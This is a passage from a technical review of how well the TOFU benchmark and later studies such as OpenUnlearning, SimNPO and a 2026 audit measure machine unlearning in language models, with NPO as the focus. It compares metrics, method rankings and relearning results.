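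That average combines utility with a forgetting score, which they compute only for the authors in the current request, so it would not show whether the model had begun to recall authors from earlier requests. Neither group compared its models with retrained ones. A high score in these tests therefore means that a model gives fluent answers without the forgotten facts, which is a different standard from the one NPO+RT met on Forget50 and Forget90. The sequential tests show that NPO's stability on one large request does not carry over to many smaller ones, but they don't contradict the NPO+RT result.

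## What later tests found about NPO and the TOFU scores

NPO's success on TOFU depends on forget quality, a score calculated from the Truth Ratio. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested whether the Truth Ratio and eleven other metrics can distinguish a model that knows a fact from one that does not. Three of the researchers, Maini, Lipton and Kolter, had helped to create TOFU. The team also reran NPO alongside seven other methods and ranked it joint fourth, with a score of 0.15, far behind the 0.53 of SimNPO, a revised version of NPO. However, combining the same scores differently puts NPO ahead of SimNPO.

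### Testing the metrics

Dorna and colleagues trained 60 copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, 30 with the facts about the Forget10 authors and 30 without. They gave the first group those facts as the original question-answer pairs, as paraphrased answers or as Wikipedia-style biographies. They trained the second group on the other authors, in some cases adding wrong answers about the Forget10 authors or biographies of real celebrities. This variety makes it harder for a metric to succeed by detecting style.

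A metric's faithfulness is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen model from the first group a higher knowledge score than one from the second. A metric that scored models at random would get 0.5. The Truth Ratio scored 0.95, the highest of the twelve metrics, and ROUGE scored 0.79. Dorna and colleagues used a modified Truth Ratio, which divides the probability of the paraphrased right answer by the sum of that probability and the probability of a wrong answer. It rises with knowledge and equals 0.5 when the model gives both answers the same probability. They also reworded the questions, because TOFU normally tests a model on the exact questions it trained on.

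The 0.95 result supports the Truth Ratio, but it does not validate forget quality, which was not among the twelve metrics. None of the 60 models had gone through unlearning, and a model that never learned a fact may be quite different internally from one that learned it and was then trained to suppress it.

A second test used about 400 unlearned models. For each metric, Dorna and colleagues kept the models that had lost at most 20 percent of their utility and whose score indicated forgetting. They then checked whether that score held up after two kinds of change.

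- **Quantization** stores a model's weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. It adds no information about the authors, so the knowledge score should not rise. The Truth Ratio scored 0.92 out of 1 for robustness.
- **Relearning** trains the model on the forgotten material again. Any model will learn something from this, so the test compares the unlearned model's gain with that of a retrained model, which really is new to the material. The Truth Ratio scored only 0.43.

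The relearning score is the retrained model's gain from relearning divided by the unlearned model's, capped at 1. A score of 0.43 means, roughly, that the unlearned models gained more than twice as much as the retrained ones. Some trace of the facts had survived in models whose Truth Ratios suggested they had forgotten them. Only one of the other eleven metrics scored lower on relearning.

Across both tests, the Truth Ratio tied for third with the probability of a paraphrased answer, at 0.73. Extraction Strength, which measures how little of an answer a model needs to see before it can complete the rest word for word, scored highest at 0.85. The Truth Ratio is therefore strong evidence when it indicates that a model still has the knowledge, but much weaker evidence when it indicates that the knowledge is gone, which is what claims of successful unlearning, including NPO's, need to show.

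### How eight methods ranked

For the comparison of methods on Forget10, Dorna and colleagues computed three scores:

- Memorization combines four metrics, including the Truth Ratio. Despite the name, a higher score means that the model has forgotten more.
- Privacy uses membership inference attacks, which are statistical tests of whether a text was in a model's training data. The score is high if the attacks give similar results on the unlearned and retrained models, so forgetting too much hurts it as well as forgetting too little.
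- Utility combines TOFU's model utility with a check for gibberish in answers about the forgotten authors.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores. The last column of the table leaves out privacy, as Dorna and colleagues do in an appendix. NPO here includes the retain term, so it corresponds to NPO+RT.

| Method | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
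| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IDK+RT | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| DPO+RT | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GA+RT ("GradDiff") | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

RMU scrambles the model's internal representations of the text to be forgotten. UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the probability of the true answer, and AltPO trains it to favor invented answers over the true one.

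NPO's low rank comes almost entirely from privacy. Its overall score is

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.52}+\frac{1}{0.06}+\frac{1}{0.99}} = \frac{3}{1.9+16.7+1.0} \approx 0.15$$

and privacy supplies 16.7 of the 19.6 in the denominator. Halving NPO's utility would barely move the result. An ordinary average would give NPO 0.52, just behind RMU at 0.53.

Without privacy in the score, GA+RT moves from last place to first and NPO overtakes SimNPO. But this ranking favors models that forget more than a retrained model would. The retrained model has a memorization score of 0.31 and a utility of 0.99. Their harmonic mean is 0.47, which is lower than the scores of six of the eight methods. (The appendix prints 0.58, apparently carried over from the main table.) Privacy belongs in the score if the aim is to match retraining. The ranking without privacy is more relevant when the aim is only to stop a model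 from revealing facts, though it does not test whether those facts can be recovered.

Dorna and colleagues also tuned the methods in a way that put NPO at a disadvantage. They say that each method got 27 trials, although the settings they list come to 27 for NPO, 24 for SimNPO and 20 for GA+RT. They then chose each method's best model by memorization and utility alone, reasoning that a real developer would have no retrained model to measure privacy against. This favours settings that forget a great deal, which then get low privacy scores. The NPO model they chose had a memorization score of 0.52, well above the retrained model's 0.31, and its privacy score was even lower than the finetuned model's 0.10. An NPO setting that forgot less might have done better.

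Zhang and colleagues had instead reported the epoch at which each method came closest to the retrained model. This difference in selection may explain much of the contrast between NPO's success in 2024 and its privacy score of 0.06. SimNPO went through the same selection as NPO in OpenUnlearning and still ended up close to the retrained model. Apparently none of its 24 settings offered a better mix of forgetting and utility, so the selection was less likely to favor a model that had forgotten too much.

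### SimNPO and reference model bias

Fan and colleagues introduced SimNPO in a NeurIPS 2025 paper. They object that NPO measures progress on every forget-set answer the same way, by the distance from the finetuned model, its reference. An answer that the finetuned model had barely learned has to become less likely by the same factor as one it had memorized. NPO therefore suppresses barely learned answers more than necessary and may not suppress memorized ones enough. Fan and colleagues call this reference model bias.

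The SimNPO paper split the Forget05 questions into two halves and finetuned a model on only one of them, along with the retain set. It then applied NPO to unlearn both halves. Forget quality was 0.00 on the memorised half and 0.47 on the half left out of training. SimNPO reached 0.70 on both, with higher utility (0.57 against 0.49). A forget set that is half unfamiliar is an extreme case, but a real deletion request could easily include facts that the model has memorised to different degrees.

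SimNPO's loss drops the reference model and adjusts for the length of the answer, |*y*|:

$$L_{SimNPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,E_F\left[\log\left(1+\pi(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)\right]$$

The full version has an additional margin parameter, which Fan and colleagues set to zero because that gave the best balance of forgetting and utility. The weight on each example's gradient becomes

$$W' = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\,\pi^{\beta/|y|}}{1+\pi^{\beta/|y|}}$$

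Unlike NPO's weights, which all start at 1, these differ between answers from the first step, and short answers get more.

Answer length matters because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. An NPO step lowers the whole sum, so a long answer loses probability per token faster than a short one. Fan and colleagues estimate that the number of steps NPO needs to forget an answer is inversely proportional to its length, while for SimNPO it does not depend on length. On Forget05, NPO scored 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half. With 100 questions in each half, those scores correspond to gaps of about 0.11 and 0.09 between the Truth Ratio curves, a difference of only two questions.

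On ordinary TOFU tasks, the adjustment for length probably matters more than the removal of the reference model. The finetuned model has memorized all the forget-set answers almost perfectly, with a typical probability per token of about 0.99. For a 25-token answer, the weights in NPO with β = 0.1 and SimNPO with β = 2.5 therefore shrink at nearly the same rate. When the probability per token has dropped to 0.15, *W* is about 0.018 for NPO, and the second factor of *W′* is about 0.017 for SimNPO. For a 10-token answer at the same probability per token, *W* would be 0.26, while the second factor of *W′* would still be about 0.017. Fan and colleagues also found that dividing by answer length, without the rest of SimNPO, made GA+RT forget much better.

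Their main TOFU results, from Llama-2-7B-chat and averaged over five runs, are:

| Task | Method | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget05 | NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Forget05 | SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Forget10 | NPO | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Forget10 | SimNPO | 0.45 | 0.62 |

GA, GA+RT and IDK+RT all had a forget quality far below 0.01, so this rerun confirms NPO's original lead over the baselines. SimNPO's lead over NPO in forget quality is smaller than it looks. The scores correspond to Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances from the retrained model of roughly 0.065 for NPO and 0.045 for SimNPO on Forget05, and 0.08 and 0.07 on Forget10 (assuming 300 questions). SimNPO's utility on Forget10 is more impressive, since 0.62 equals the finetuned model's score.

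But NPO might have come closer to SimNPO's utility if Fan and colleagues had tried a wider range of retain weights. They tried weights from 0.5 to 1.5 for NPO, although larger weights had improved utility in the original Forget10 experiment. For SimNPO they tried 0.05 to 0.25. Because SimNPO divides the forgetting term by the answer's length, these weights have about the same relative effect on a 25-token answer as 1.25 to 6.25 would in NPO.

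The sample answers show flaws in both methods. NPO sometimes inserted stray German words such as "Hinweis" ("note") into English sentences, while SimNPO did not. Both models repeated "running" over and over when asked about the writing style of Raven Marais, an invented author. A baseline in the TOFU paper had also had trouble with Marais. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that SimNPO, like NPO, works by pushing the model away from what it knew and inevitably loses some utility.

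In the SimNPO paper's relearning tests on Forget05, forget quality started higher and declined more slowly with SimNPO than with NPO. NPO was especially vulnerable to relearning short answers, as expected from the argument about length.

### Two reruns from 2026

The attention-smoothing paper by Zare Zade and colleagues includes a rerun on a newer, larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell shows utility first and forgetting second, both out of 100.

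| Method | Forget01 | Forget05 | Forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA+KL | 36 / 75 | 36 / 0 | 54 / 2 |
| NPO+KL | 68 / 59 | 60 / 61 | 66 / 57 |
| Attention smoothing | 78 / 78 | 72 / 74 | 72 / 77 |

NPO still avoids the collapse seen with gradient ascent, but attention smoothing beats NPO on both scores in every task. On Forget10 with the older Llama-2-7B, NPO+KL had scored 57 for utility and 70 for forgetting, so changing the model raised one score and lowered the other.

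None of these numbers is comparable with TOFU's forget quality or model utility. The utility score adds measures of repetition, similarity to the finetuned model's answers and logical agreement with the true answer. The forgetting score is a harmonic mean of five numbers, one of which is 1 − min(*R*, 1/*R*), where *R* is the Truth Ratio. As defined, this term is zero when a model assigns equal probability to true and false answers, which is the behavior expected in TOFU from a model that never learned the facts. A retrained model could therefore do badly on the forgetting score.

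In *Measure, Don't Optimize* (August 2026), Song, Liu and colleagues audited 398 unlearned models that Dorna and colleagues had released for Forget10. They asked questions that implied a forgotten author without naming the person. When a model did not give the name, they checked whether the name was still prominent in the model's intermediate computations. They scored this prominence on a scale where 0 is the level in a retrained model and 1 is the level in the finetuned model.

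| Method | Models above the retrained level | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 46% | 0.00 |
| GA+RT | 85% | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | 98% | 0.62 |
| All eight methods | 85% | 0.69 |

NPO does best of all eight methods here and SimNPO is among the worst, the reverse of their order in OpenUnlearning. The two findings are compatible because the privacy score penalises any departure from the retrained model, including forgetting too much, whereas the share in the table counts only models that retain too much. A method that forgets too much, as the NPO model chosen in OpenUnlearning seems to have done, can therefore do badly on the privacy score and well in the table. The audit also covers all the released settings, not just the best one for each method, so the 46 percent describes a range of NPO models that few people would deploy.

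Song and colleagues then retrained a subset of the models on facts about some of the forgotten authors and measured how much they recovered about the others. Models with higher audit scores tended to recover more (a rank correlation of 0.35) and needed fewer training steps (−0.70). The correlation with the amount recovered hardly changed after the researchers controlled for forget quality and model utility, so the audit adds information that the TOFU scores lack. But it could not predict which facts would return. Song and colleagues report no separate recovery rate for NPO. Its low audit score suggests, but does not establish, that its models resist relearning better than most.

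A low audit score is weaker evidence of unlearning when the model was trained to lower it. When Song and colleagues added the audit score to an unlearning objective, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that came back rose from 28 to 39 percent. Training had apparently made the names harder for the audit to detect without removing them.

### Are the benchmarks weak measures of progress?

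A 2025 position paper by Thaker, Hu and colleagues criticises unlearning benchmarks more broadly, calling them "weak measures of progress" in its title. According to Song and colleagues, the objection is that a model can suppress an answer and still get credit for forgetting it. Dorna and colleagues cite the paper when discussing the limitations of their own work. They accept that benchmarks like TOFU may not reflect how models learn and unlearn in practice, and that even the division into a forget set and a retain set needs more scrutiny. They also cite Doshi and Stickland, who found that rewording the questions can raise an unlearned model's score for retained knowledge tenfold.

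The relearning results support the suppression part of this criticism. A model can match the retrained model's Truth Ratios and still recover the facts much faster than a model that never knew them. NPO's forget quality on TOFU is evidence of how a model rates a set of prepared answers at one moment. A company deleting personal data would need to know more, including how easily the model can recover the facts.

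In TOFU's favour, the experiments that exposed these weaknesses depended on it. Because TOFU's author profiles are invented, Dorna and colleagues could be sure which of their 60 models had seen the facts, and they could check every metric against that record. They do not present this as a reply to Thaker and colleagues, but it is a good but partial one. For a real person's details picked up in pretraining, researchers would usually have no comparable model known not to have seen them. TOFU is therefore useful for finding out when a score misleads, but less useful for deciding whether NPO would remove such details from a deployed model, since nobody can run the same check there.
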